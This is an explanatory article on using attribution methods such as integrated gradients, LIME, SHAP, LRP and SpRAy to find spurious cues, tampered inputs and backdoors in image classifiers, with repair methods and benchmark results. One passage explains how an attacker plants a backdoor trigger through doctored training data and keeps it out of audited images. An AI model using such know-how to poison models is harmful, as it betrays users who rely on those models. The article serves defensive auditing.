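# Using explanation methods to find faults and tampered inputs in image and text models

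## How explanation methods work and what they can be asked to detect

An explanation method, or interpreter, is a procedure that takes a trained model, usually with one input, and shows what the model's output depended on. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined an image classifier that recognised horses with excellent accuracy on its test set. A heatmap, which colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to the output, attributed most of the output to the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag.

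The tag is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Test accuracy could not expose the fault because the test pictures came from the same collection and carried the same tags. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that validation and test splits often contain the training data's spurious correlations, so a flawed model keeps its high score through selection and evaluation. Researchers therefore use explanation methods to detect both such faults and inputs altered to fool a model.

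### Logits, gradients and three ways to score a feature

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. It computes a raw score for each class, called the logit, and usually converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. An explanation can target either the logit or the probability. The choice matters because an optimiser can raise the probability of "horse" just by lowering the logits of the other classes. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the logit when they generated images to represent a class.

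An attribution is a score for each pixel, word or other input feature, saying how much it contributed to one output. The cheapest way to get one is the gradient: the list of rates at which the output $f$ changes when each input feature changes slightly and the others stay put. Simonyan and colleagues justified its use by an approximation. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image $x_0$ a linear function fits it well:

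$$f(x) \approx w^{\top}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The method then ranks the pixels by the size of their entries in $w$. For a colour image, it uses the largest absolute value across the colour channels. Computing the whole map takes a single backward pass through the network.

The plain gradient can be zero even for a feature that the output depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 rather than 1 if $x$ were 0. The same can happen when a model is very confident in its answer, because small changes to the feature that made it confident no longer affect the output.

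Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any evidence, such as a black image or a text whose word vectors are all zero. The method walks in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, collects the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

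In the flat example this gives 1, the full change in the output. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points.

Leave-one-out does without gradients. It removes a feature, runs the model again and records the drop:

$$\phi_i(x) = f(x) - f(x_{(i)})$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the input with feature $i$ set to a reference value, often 0. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, apply the formula to the probability of the predicted class rather than to its logit. For text, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erase a word and measure the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. A negative score on their measure marks a word whose removal would improve the prediction, so it is a natural place to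 look for the cause of an error. The image version is usually called occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of a picture and observed the classifier's output. Covering patches takes fewer runs than covering single pixels, which would need 10,000 extra runs for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels.

### Why sound methods disagree

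A small function shows how much the three methods' results can differ. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0), so the output is 6 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, which gives (3, 2). Integrated gradients uses the path $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$, so the score of $x_1$ is $2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 3$ and the score of $x_2$ is $3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 3$. Under leave-one-out, setting either feature to 0 reduces the product from 6 to 0, so each feature scores 6.

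| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 | Effect of a tiny change, per unit |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 | Share of the change from the baseline |
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 6 | 12 | Loss from removing one feature alone |

Both methods are working as intended here. The gradient measures a rate of change, so its entries need not add up to the output. Leave-one-out counts the joint effect of the two features twice because removing either one eliminates the whole effect. It can also undercount. If the output is the larger of two features and both equal 1, removing either one changes nothing, so both score 0. For the same reason, a leave-one-out check could miss a classifier's reliance on a watermark that appears in two corners of a picture.

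The baseline matters as much as the method. Moving it from (0, 0) to (2, 0) changes the integrated gradients result to (0, 6) for the same model and input, because $x_1$ no longer differs from its baseline value. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns exactly zero to every black pixel, even those in a black sticker that controls the output. Leave-one-out also assigns these pixels zero if it uses black as the replacement value.

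Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through this product at (1, 1) and trace such disagreements to choices that users make, often without noticing: the reference point, the path from it, and the way of making a feature absent. They conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. This is a good rule for audits too, but it doesn't resolve a problem that Sundararajan and colleagues raised about experiments that score attributions. An odd result may come from a faulty model, a faulty attribution method, or a masked input unlike anything in the training data.

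### Six more methods

LIME replaces the model, in the neighbourhood of one input, with something simple enough to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switch random groups of words, or of image patches, on and off, record the model's output $f(z)$ for each variant $z$, and fit a linear function $g$ to the results. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

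where $z'$ lists which pieces are present, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to variants close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations, in their case by capping the number of words or patches. The fitted weights are the attribution. The vocabulary of pieces limits what LIME can express: as Ribeiro and colleagues concede, the presence or absence of patches cannot explain a model that labels every sepia-toned picture "retro".

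SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows the Shapley value from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine revealing the features one by one, in random order, and crediting each with the change in output at the moment it appears. Its SHAP value is the average credit over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

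where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. In the product example, with unknown features set to 0, whichever feature arrives second earns all 6, so each averages 3 and SHAP agrees with integrated gradients. The two part company elsewhere. For the smaller of two numbers, at input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients credits the first feature with everything, while the Shapley average splits the credit evenly; Sundararajan and colleagues thought the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

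Exact SHAP values require about $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, so users approximate them. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values without its complexity penalty and with a particular weighting of the variants. They used this result to build a sampling method called Kernel SHAP. Choosing how to fill in features treated as unknown is harder. Filling in a feature independently of the others can create inputs that never occur, such as half a face. Filling it in consistently with the others can give credit to a feature the model ignores because it is correlated with one the model uses.

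Grad-CAM trades detail for speed. Convolutional networks, the standard image architecture when Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed it, turn a picture into a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and draws

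$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. The resulting grid measured 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, and software stretches it over the full image. A small tag or sticker therefore shows up as a blurred patch, which may be enough to locate it but not to say what it is.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced a different method, LRP, which produced the horse heatmap. LRP starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. In the basic rule, each neuron divides its share of the score among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed, and the total stays the same at every layer. *What is relevant in a text document?*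 applies LRP to text, producing scores that count for or against a class. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that two networks that compute the same function by different internal steps can receive different LRP scores. Sarpong and Commey make a milder criticism, accepting that the standard rules avoid the problem in specific families of networks.

Feature synthesis drops the given input altogether. It builds an input from scratch that strongly produces a chosen output or internal activation, by starting from a blank or random image and following the gradient uphill. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the goal as

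$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; f_l(x) - R(x)$$

where $f_l$ is the activation of a neuron in layer $l$ and $R$ penalises unnatural images. The penalty is essential. Without it the search tends to end in noise that excites the neuron and means nothing to a person. Stronger versions search only among pictures that a separate image generator can produce. Text is harder to synthesise, because words come in whole units and there is no small step from one to the next.

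Influence functions trace an output back to the training data rather than to parts of the input. They estimate how much the model's error on one test input would change if a given training example had slightly more or less weight in training. The estimate uses the gradients of the errors on the two examples and the curvature of the training objective, so the user doesn't have to retrain the model for each example. The result is a ranking of training examples, which is useful when searching for wrong labels or data that an attacker has inserted.

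The methods a user can run depend on what the user can access. Leave-one-out, LIME and Kernel SHAP work with black-box access, which means submitting inputs and reading the output scores. The gradient methods, Grad-CAM, LRP and the form of feature synthesis described here need white-box access, which means access to the weights and internal activations. Influence functions need both white-box access and the training data.

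### What can be wrong

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) classifies faults by where they arise in training or using a model, in order to test explanation methods on each kind. Training chooses parameters $\theta$ that minimise a loss $L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{train}}; \theta)$ over training inputs and labels. The trained model then computes $f_\theta(x_{\text{test}})$ for a test input, and each component of either step can be faulty.

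Defects in the training data, such as spurious cues and wrong labels, occur in $X_{\text{train}}$ or $Y_{\text{train}}$. For example, if every bird in the collection appears against a blue sky, a model can learn to associate the sky with the label "bird". The model reproduces these defects even if the training procedure works perfectly.

Parameter defects are faults in the model's parameters, $\theta$. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a programming error that resets some of the weights to their starting values after training. The model then computes a different function from the one that training produced, even though the data and the input are fine.

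At test time, the problem is in the input, $x_{\text{test}}$. The input may be unsuitable because it comes from a different population than the training data or was prepared differently. It may also be an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong output. The change is often too faint for a person to see in an image, and may be a swapped word or a misspelling in a text. The attacker does not need to influence the model's training, because the attack exploits weaknesses left by ordinary training.

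Adebayo and colleagues considered only accidental faults, so their scheme leaves out backdoors. A backdoor, which some papers call a trojan, is a planted fault that makes a model misbehave when a particular feature, the trigger, is present. An attacker can plant one by changing the weights directly or by adding doctored examples to the training data, such as pictures with a small yellow square, all labelled "speed limit". The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test will miss the backdoor.

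A backdoor therefore fits more than one category in the classification. It enters through the data or the parameters, but does its damage only when an input contains the trigger. It also works much like a spurious cue, although an attacker plants it deliberately. When Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the source tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse", as it would with a planted trigger. A tool that finds one may therefore find the other. However, spurious cues tend to occur in the available data, where a heatmap can highlight them, while a competent attacker keeps the trigger out of every picture that an auditor is likely to see.

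### Abnormal inputs and abnormal models

Detecting an abnormal input and detecting an abnormal model should be treated as separate problems. Somebody running a content filter has to check each item within moments, using a model that is already deployed. Before deploying a downloaded model, somebody needs to check the model itself, but only once, and can spend days doing so. Ribeiro and colleagues make much the same distinction between trusting a prediction and trusting a model.

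Detecting adversarial examples means checking the input, since the model may be no more faulty than any other. Detecting spurious cues or damaged weights means checking the model. Both checks apply to backdoors, because the fault is in the model and each input with the trigger is also unusual.

Explanation methods match only loosely with the questions they can answer. Attributions seem suited to questions about inputs, and feature synthesis to questions about models. Du and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they link local explanations, which cover a single prediction, to trust in that prediction, and global explanations to trust in the model. But many local explanations taken together can also characterise a model. Ribeiro and colleagues select a small, representative set for a person to read, and Lapuschkin and colleagues group the heatmaps of a whole dataset so that unusual strategies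 stand out.

An explanation alone cannot show whether a model is faulty or an input has been tampered with. A heatmap centred on the corner of a picture, for example, must be compared with some standard of what is normal. One possible standard is a reference set of models or inputs known to be normal. To check an input, an analyst might compute attributions for a thousand ordinary images, reduce each image's attributions to a single number, such as how widely the scores spread, and flag any new image whose number falls outside the usual range. To check a model, the analyst would compare it with other models trained for the same task by people they trust.

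The other standard is what a person expects the model to rely on. If a heatmap shows that a model labeled a picture a horse because of a source tag, a person can recognize the fault without comparing many heatmaps. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical case in which patients' identification numbers correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and the validation data. This problem would be hard to notice from the predictions alone, but an explanation that listed the number among its reasons would reveal it.

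These standards fail in different cases. A reference set can share the fault. If its pictures of horses also carry tags, a heatmap centred on the tag is typical and will pass a statistical comparison. A person would notice that fault, but people also object to sound explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which the attribution covers part of the leaf as well as the insect. The leaf may be fair evidence, since context helps to identify an animal. For many inputs, the viewer has no expectation to compare the explanation with, as when a non-specialist looks at a tissue sample.

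With a reference set, a detector can score each case, and a common measure of how well those scores separate anomalous cases from normal ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two tampered images score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The tampered image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Computing AUROC requires cases already known to be normal or anomalous, so researchers often tamper with images or plant faults in models themselves.

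AUROC measures how well a detector ranks anomalous inputs above normal ones. It does not specify a threshold for raising an alarm or account for how rare anomalies are. For example, a detector might catch 90% of tampered inputs and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones. If one input in a thousand is tampered with, then out of 100,000 inputs the detector will catch 90 of the 100 tampered ones and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than one in fifty flagged inputs will have been tampered with.

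## Finding and removing wrong cues in image classifiers

The horse classifier's reliance on a source tag came to light because somebody looked at its heatmaps. To search for such faults systematically, and to remove them, an analyst works through seven steps:

1. Choose images from every class, including some that the model gets wrong.
2. Compute a heatmap for each image.
3. Group the heatmaps, so that a person can read a few typical ones instead of thousands.
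4. Name the suspected cue and decide whether it really is irrelevant to the task.
5. Add the cue to some images, remove it from others, and check that the output changes.
6. Repair the model or its training data.
7. Test the repaired model on images where the cue and the label come apart, such as horses without tags and cars with them.

The evidence for the first five steps consists mostly of individual cases. For the repairs, researchers have run side-by-side comparisons.

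### Choosing images and reading their heatmaps

The rarer a cue is, the more heatmaps a person must read to find it. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so someone who reads the heatmaps for ten random pictures has an 11% chance of seeing no tag. If a cue appears in one picture out of fifty, the chance of missing it in ten is 82%.

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed SP-LIME, a procedure for choosing which explanations to read when there isn't time to read them all. It gives more importance to features that explain many inputs, then repeatedly picks the input whose explanation adds the most importance not yet covered. They used it on newsgroup posts, where the same word recurs in many documents. They left the image version to future work. Unlike a word, a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in the next.

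"Why Should I Trust You?" reports a test of whether explanations help people notice a wrong cue in images. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. The number who trusted the classifier fell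 from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

This result is encouraging, but the sample was small and the case was easy. The researchers had planted one simple cue, and nearly half of the students suspected it before seeing any explanation, perhaps because the two mistakes revealed it. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so the second look may account for part of the change.

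### Grouping thousands of heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues partly automated the grouping with a method called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It starts from LRP heatmaps of all the images of interest, for example every picture that shows a horse, and shrinks them to the same small size. It then scores how similar each pair of heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is. One common choice is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

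which equals 1 for identical heatmaps and approaches 0 for very different ones. The setting $\sigma$ controls how quickly the score falls. Users can also keep only the scores between each heatmap and its nearest neighbours, and set the others to 0.

The scores form a matrix $S$. With $D$ as the diagonal matrix of its row sums, SpRAy computes

$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

and finds the eigenvalues of $L$, which indicate how many groups there are. Take four heatmaps that form two pairs, with similarity 1 within a pair and 0.1 between the pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1 and 1. Two are small, then comes a jump, and a jump after the second eigenvalue points to two groups. This jump is known as the eigengap.

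The eigenvectors for the smallest eigenvalues give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, and an ordinary clustering algorithm can group the heatmaps by these coordinates. A person then looks at examples from each cluster. It often helps to plot the heatmaps with t-SNE, which draws complicated data in two dimensions and keeps similar items close together.

SpRAy produced four clusters for the horse pictures. In one, the heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another they highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the remaining two they highlighted the source tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. SpRAy needed no prior information about the tags, but a person still had to recognise what the heatmaps in each cluster had in common.

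The classifier with this fault was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises many small patches of a picture and passes the summary to a linear classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with a deep neural network that scored almost the same on horses. The network had an average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks the right pictures first, of 81.6%, compared with 80.5% for the Fisher vector model. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider.

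SpRAy then exposed a different fault in the network. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software filled the empty borders by repeating the edge pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had missed this when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. A large eigengap for the aeroplane class led them to the cluster, and changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

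### Confirming that the cue matters

A highlighted region justifies only a suspicion, because the attribution method may be wrong. The analyst therefore tests the cue by changing it and leaving the rest of the picture alone. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the model detected a horse. An edit can also change the output simply because it leaves an unnatural patch, so the analyst needs a control. Here the neural network served as the control, and its output barely changed when they removed the tag.

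An unusual picture can sometimes show that a model relies on a wrong cue, without any need to edit images. The Fisher vector model's heatmaps for boats mostly highlighted the water at the bottom of the picture. The model classified a photograph of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane".

In medicine, the same kind of test can use data from different hospitals. In their *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender describe a well-known case from Zech and colleagues (2018). A model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on markers specific to each hospital instead of signs of disease in the lungs. The markers helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common among patients at some hospitals than at others. Suppose 90% of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia and 10% of those from another do.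 If the two hospitals supply equal numbers of images, a model that only identifies the hospital is right 90% of the time, yet it cannot tell a sick patient from a healthy one at either hospital. Measuring performance within each hospital would reveal the fault.

Whether a cue is wrong depends on the task as well as the model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise through data collection. Water birds appear near water more often than land birds do, while a photographer's signature on all the water birds in a collection comes from how the pictures were gathered. The signature is irrelevant, but the water is irrelevant only if the task is to classify birds by their own appearance. Somebody has to decide whether the water is a wrong cue before repairing the model, because a model that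 stops using it may do worse on typical pictures even as it improves on unusual ones.

### Ways to repair the model

The most direct repair is to remove the cue from the training images and retrain the model. Cropping might be enough for a tag in a corner, but it does not remove a colour cast over the whole image. Researchers have therefore developed methods that change the training objective, the internal activations or the mix of training images.

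Right for the Right Reasons, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a term to the training loss that grows when the model's attributions are large in regions that a person has marked as irrelevant. To keep its loss low, the model must then rely on other regions. The method requires someone to mark the irrelevant regions, and it suits only cues that occupy a specific part of the image.

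The Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) family of methods works on a model's internal activations. The user needs images of one class, some with the cue and some without, and records the activations $a$ they produce in a chosen layer. A simple way to estimate the direction that represents the cue is to subtract the average activation without the cue from the average with it. Using a single class keeps real differences between classes out of the estimate. The direction is then scaled to length 1 to give $v$, a type of concept activation vector.

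Projective ClArC, or P-ClArC, inserts a step after the chosen layer that replaces each activation with

$$h(a) = (I - vv^{\top})\,a + vv^{\top}z$$

where $z$ is the average activation of images without the cue. The formula leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged and sets the component along $v$ to the same value for every image. For example, with $v = (0, 1)$, $z = (2, 1)$ and $a = (3, 5)$, the result is $(3, 1)$. The later layers can no longer tell from this component whether the cue is present. However, the projection also erases any real evidence that happens to lie along $v$. And it applies to all classes alike, even if the feature is a wrong cue for one class and good evidence for another.

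Right Reason ClArC, or RR-ClArC, uses the same direction in a penalty. It continues training with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss. The second term measures how much the output would change if the activation moved slightly along $v$, so reducing it makes the model less sensitive to the cue. The user can switch the penalty off for particular classes. The number $\lambda$ sets its strength.

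Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds new training images. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version. An image generator produces a counterfactual, which is a version of an image with a small, realistic change that makes the model switch its answer. A teacher, who may be a person who knows the subject, then judges whether the true class has changed too.

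Suppose a model has learned that a bold watermark means "smiling". To turn an unsmiling face into a smiling one, the generator may darken the watermark and leave the mouth unchanged. The teacher rejects the change, and the picture is added to the training data with the label "not smiling". After enough such additions, the watermark no longer predicts the label, and further training makes the model rely more on the mouth. Feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts, measures progress without requiring anybody to label the cue.

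CFKD can work even when the cue and the label coincide perfectly in the training data, because it creates the missing examples where they don't. The ClArC methods need examples with and without the cue in at least one class. Two popular methods that don't use explanations, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) and Group DRO, need examples of every combination of class and cue. DFR retrains only the last layer on a balanced set of images, while Group DRO gives extra weight during training to the groups with the highest losses.

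### How the repairs compare

Delzer and Bender tested these five methods, apart from Right for the Right Reasons, on five image collections with two classes each:

- Squares contains artificial images in which the brightness of a small square determines the class, and the brightness of the background is the wrong cue.
- CelebA Smiling contains photographs of celebrities, with a watermark whose opacity goes with smiling.
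- CelebA Blond uses the same photographs to classify hair colour, with gender as the wrong cue.
- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases, where a colour cast gives away the hospital.
- Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The number of cell layers determines the stage, but size goes with it.

The datasets were deliberately difficult. Each one except Follicles had only 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class followed the cue, leaving 8 training images and 2 validation images in each of the two rare groups, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark. In the asymmetric version, the cue was evenly split in one class and almost constant in the other, so there was only one rare group. Follicles kept its natural mix of 1,507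 images, about 18% of which did not follow the cue.

All the models were ResNet-18 networks, a standard small architecture, trained from scratch. The main measure was average group accuracy, which is the mean accuracy across the four combinations of class and cue, each weighted equally. In the symmetric version, a model that relies only on the cue gets two groups right and two wrong, and scores 50%.

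On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected model scored 97.5% on the validation images, but its accuracy on the test images averaged 51.1% across groups and was only 1.8% in the worst group. Its training accuracy was perfect in every group, including the rare ones, evidently because it had fitted the few exceptions individually. Even checking training accuracy group by group would therefore have missed the fault.

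The table gives average group accuracy on the test images, in percent, when the methods that need cue labels received the true labels.

| Collection | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
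| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean of the nine rows | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

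An explanation-based method came first in eight of the nine rows, and CFKD in six. But the repairs were often incomplete. On symmetric Smiling, even CFKD got only 51.2% right in its worst group. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, since judging whether an altered tissue image is realistic takes expertise in pathology.

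The comparison also favours CFKD because its teacher was a second model, trained on a balanced version of the data in which the cue did not predict the label. Someone with a real faulty model would not have such a teacher and would need a person instead. With four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, that person would have to make about 4,000 judgements, whereas labelling the cue for the other methods would take 1,000. CFKD's advantage is that the teacher doesn't have to know what the cue is. In a smaller experiment on Squares, Bender and colleagues found that a human teacher also improved the model, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance.

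DFR, however, was at a disadvantage on most collections. Its developers recommend retraining the last layer on images the model has not seen, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare and used 32 of the training images instead. The models usually classified all 32 correctly already, so there was almost no error left to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images, it came second. The results therefore support explanation-based repair mainly when exceptions are very scarce, and they provide less evidence about cases where a user can collect a few hundred.

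Bender, who led the development of CFKD, and Delzer, a co-author of the 2025 paper on it, both worked on the comparison. Many of the scores in the 2025 paper are identical to those in the comparison, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

Choosing the settings was as difficult as choosing the method. With two validation images in a rare group, a single image changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. A search through many settings will easily find one that gets both images right by luck. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, the validation score was best when the projection came after the first layer, but the test score was best after the sixth. RR-ClArC has more settings, including a penalty strength that Delzer and Bender varied from 0.1 to 10 million. Small adjustments sometimes changed its results drastically. P-ClArC usually finished its additional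 training in one or two minutes, while CFKD needed the most computing of any method.

### Where SpRAy fell short

The results in the table apply when the images containing the cue are already labeled. Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain these labels with SpRAy, which was much harder than the horse example suggests. They got no usable labels for either version of Blond or for asymmetric Smiling, and for symmetric Camelyon17 they got usable labels for only one of the two classes.

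SpRAy worked almost perfectly on Squares, where the cue is simple and obvious. On symmetric Smiling, it put 30 images into the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only 6 of them belonged there. This was surprising because SpRAy was originally demonstrated on a watermark, the tag on the horse pictures. That tag was either present or absent, and it was fairly common. In symmetric Smiling, every face had a watermark, its opacity varied continuously, and only 10 of the 500 unsmiling faces had a bold one.

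Some clusters reflected real patterns other than the intended cue. On Camelyon17, SpRAy picked out a handful of images with a black bar across them, all in the same class. On Blond, it often grouped the faces by background colour. These clusters might be useful to an auditor with no particular cue in mind, but they also show that a conspicuous cluster can draw attention away from a more important one.

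The process also wasn't very automatic. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, probably because the groups differed so much in size, so Delzer and Bender had to plot the heatmaps in two dimensions and outline the clusters by hand. They also had to try different layers of the network, and the best layer varied with the collection. They knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could reproduce the results.

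Repairing a model with poor labels can make it less accurate. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC reduced average group accuracy on Follicles from the uncorrected model's 72.5% to 68.8%. P-ClArC was more robust and improved the model on all five collections for which Delzer and Bender could run it. Label quality does not explain every difference. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC reached 86.8% with SpRAy's labels and 79.6% with the true ones, although the two sets of labels were almost identical. The tiny validation set probably caused that gap.

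### Large pretrained models

Many users now adapt a large model that somebody else has trained on a huge collection of images. This broad training might make the model less dependent on the quirks of a small dataset. Bender and colleagues tested this with UNI, a large model for pathology images, on 1,000 Camelyon17 images in which the hospital's colour cast correlated with the diagnosis. They compared a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with two versions of UNI, one with a single linear layer trained on top and one with the whole model adjusted. The scores are again average group accuracy in percent.

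| Starting point | Uncorrected | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 from scratch | 55.3 | 71.9 | 78.7 |
| UNI, whole model adjusted | 67.9 | 68.3 | 70.6 |
| UNI, linear layer only | 70.6 | 73.6 | 75.2 |

Pretraining helped considerably before any repair, but it did not solve the problem. It also made the repairs less effective, and after repair ResNet-18 outperformed the much larger UNI. This may be because UNI already represents the colour cast so strongly that a repair that changes little of the model cannot remove it. Bender and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kömen and colleagues, who found that such pathology models encode differences between scanners and between laboratories' tissue preparation methods, and that these differences harm diagnosis.

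These results are limited evidence because they come from one task and one pretrained model. The scores also depend on details of the set-up. DFR scored 71.9% on the ResNet-18 here but 63.2% in Delzer and Bender's comparison, even though the uncorrected score was the same in both.

### Cues that heatmaps miss

A heatmap shows where the evidence is, so it works best for a cue that occupies its own region of the image. Follicle size has no separate region, so the heatmap can highlight the follicle whether the model relies on the number of cell layers or on size, and a person who expects the follicle to matter will see nothing wrong. Bender and colleagues list further blind spots, including sensitivity to an object's position, an image's colour profile, and the absence of a feature. If a model classifies an image as healthy because a certain stain is missing, there are no stained pixels to highlight.

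A tag whose position varies between images poses a milder problem. Each heatmap may highlight the tag correctly, but SpRAy's basic version compares heatmaps pixel by pixel, so two heatmaps that highlight the same tag in opposite corners are as different as a heatmap highlighting a tag and one highlighting a horse. Computing the attributions in a deeper layer can help, because the same internal feature may respond to the tag wherever it appears.

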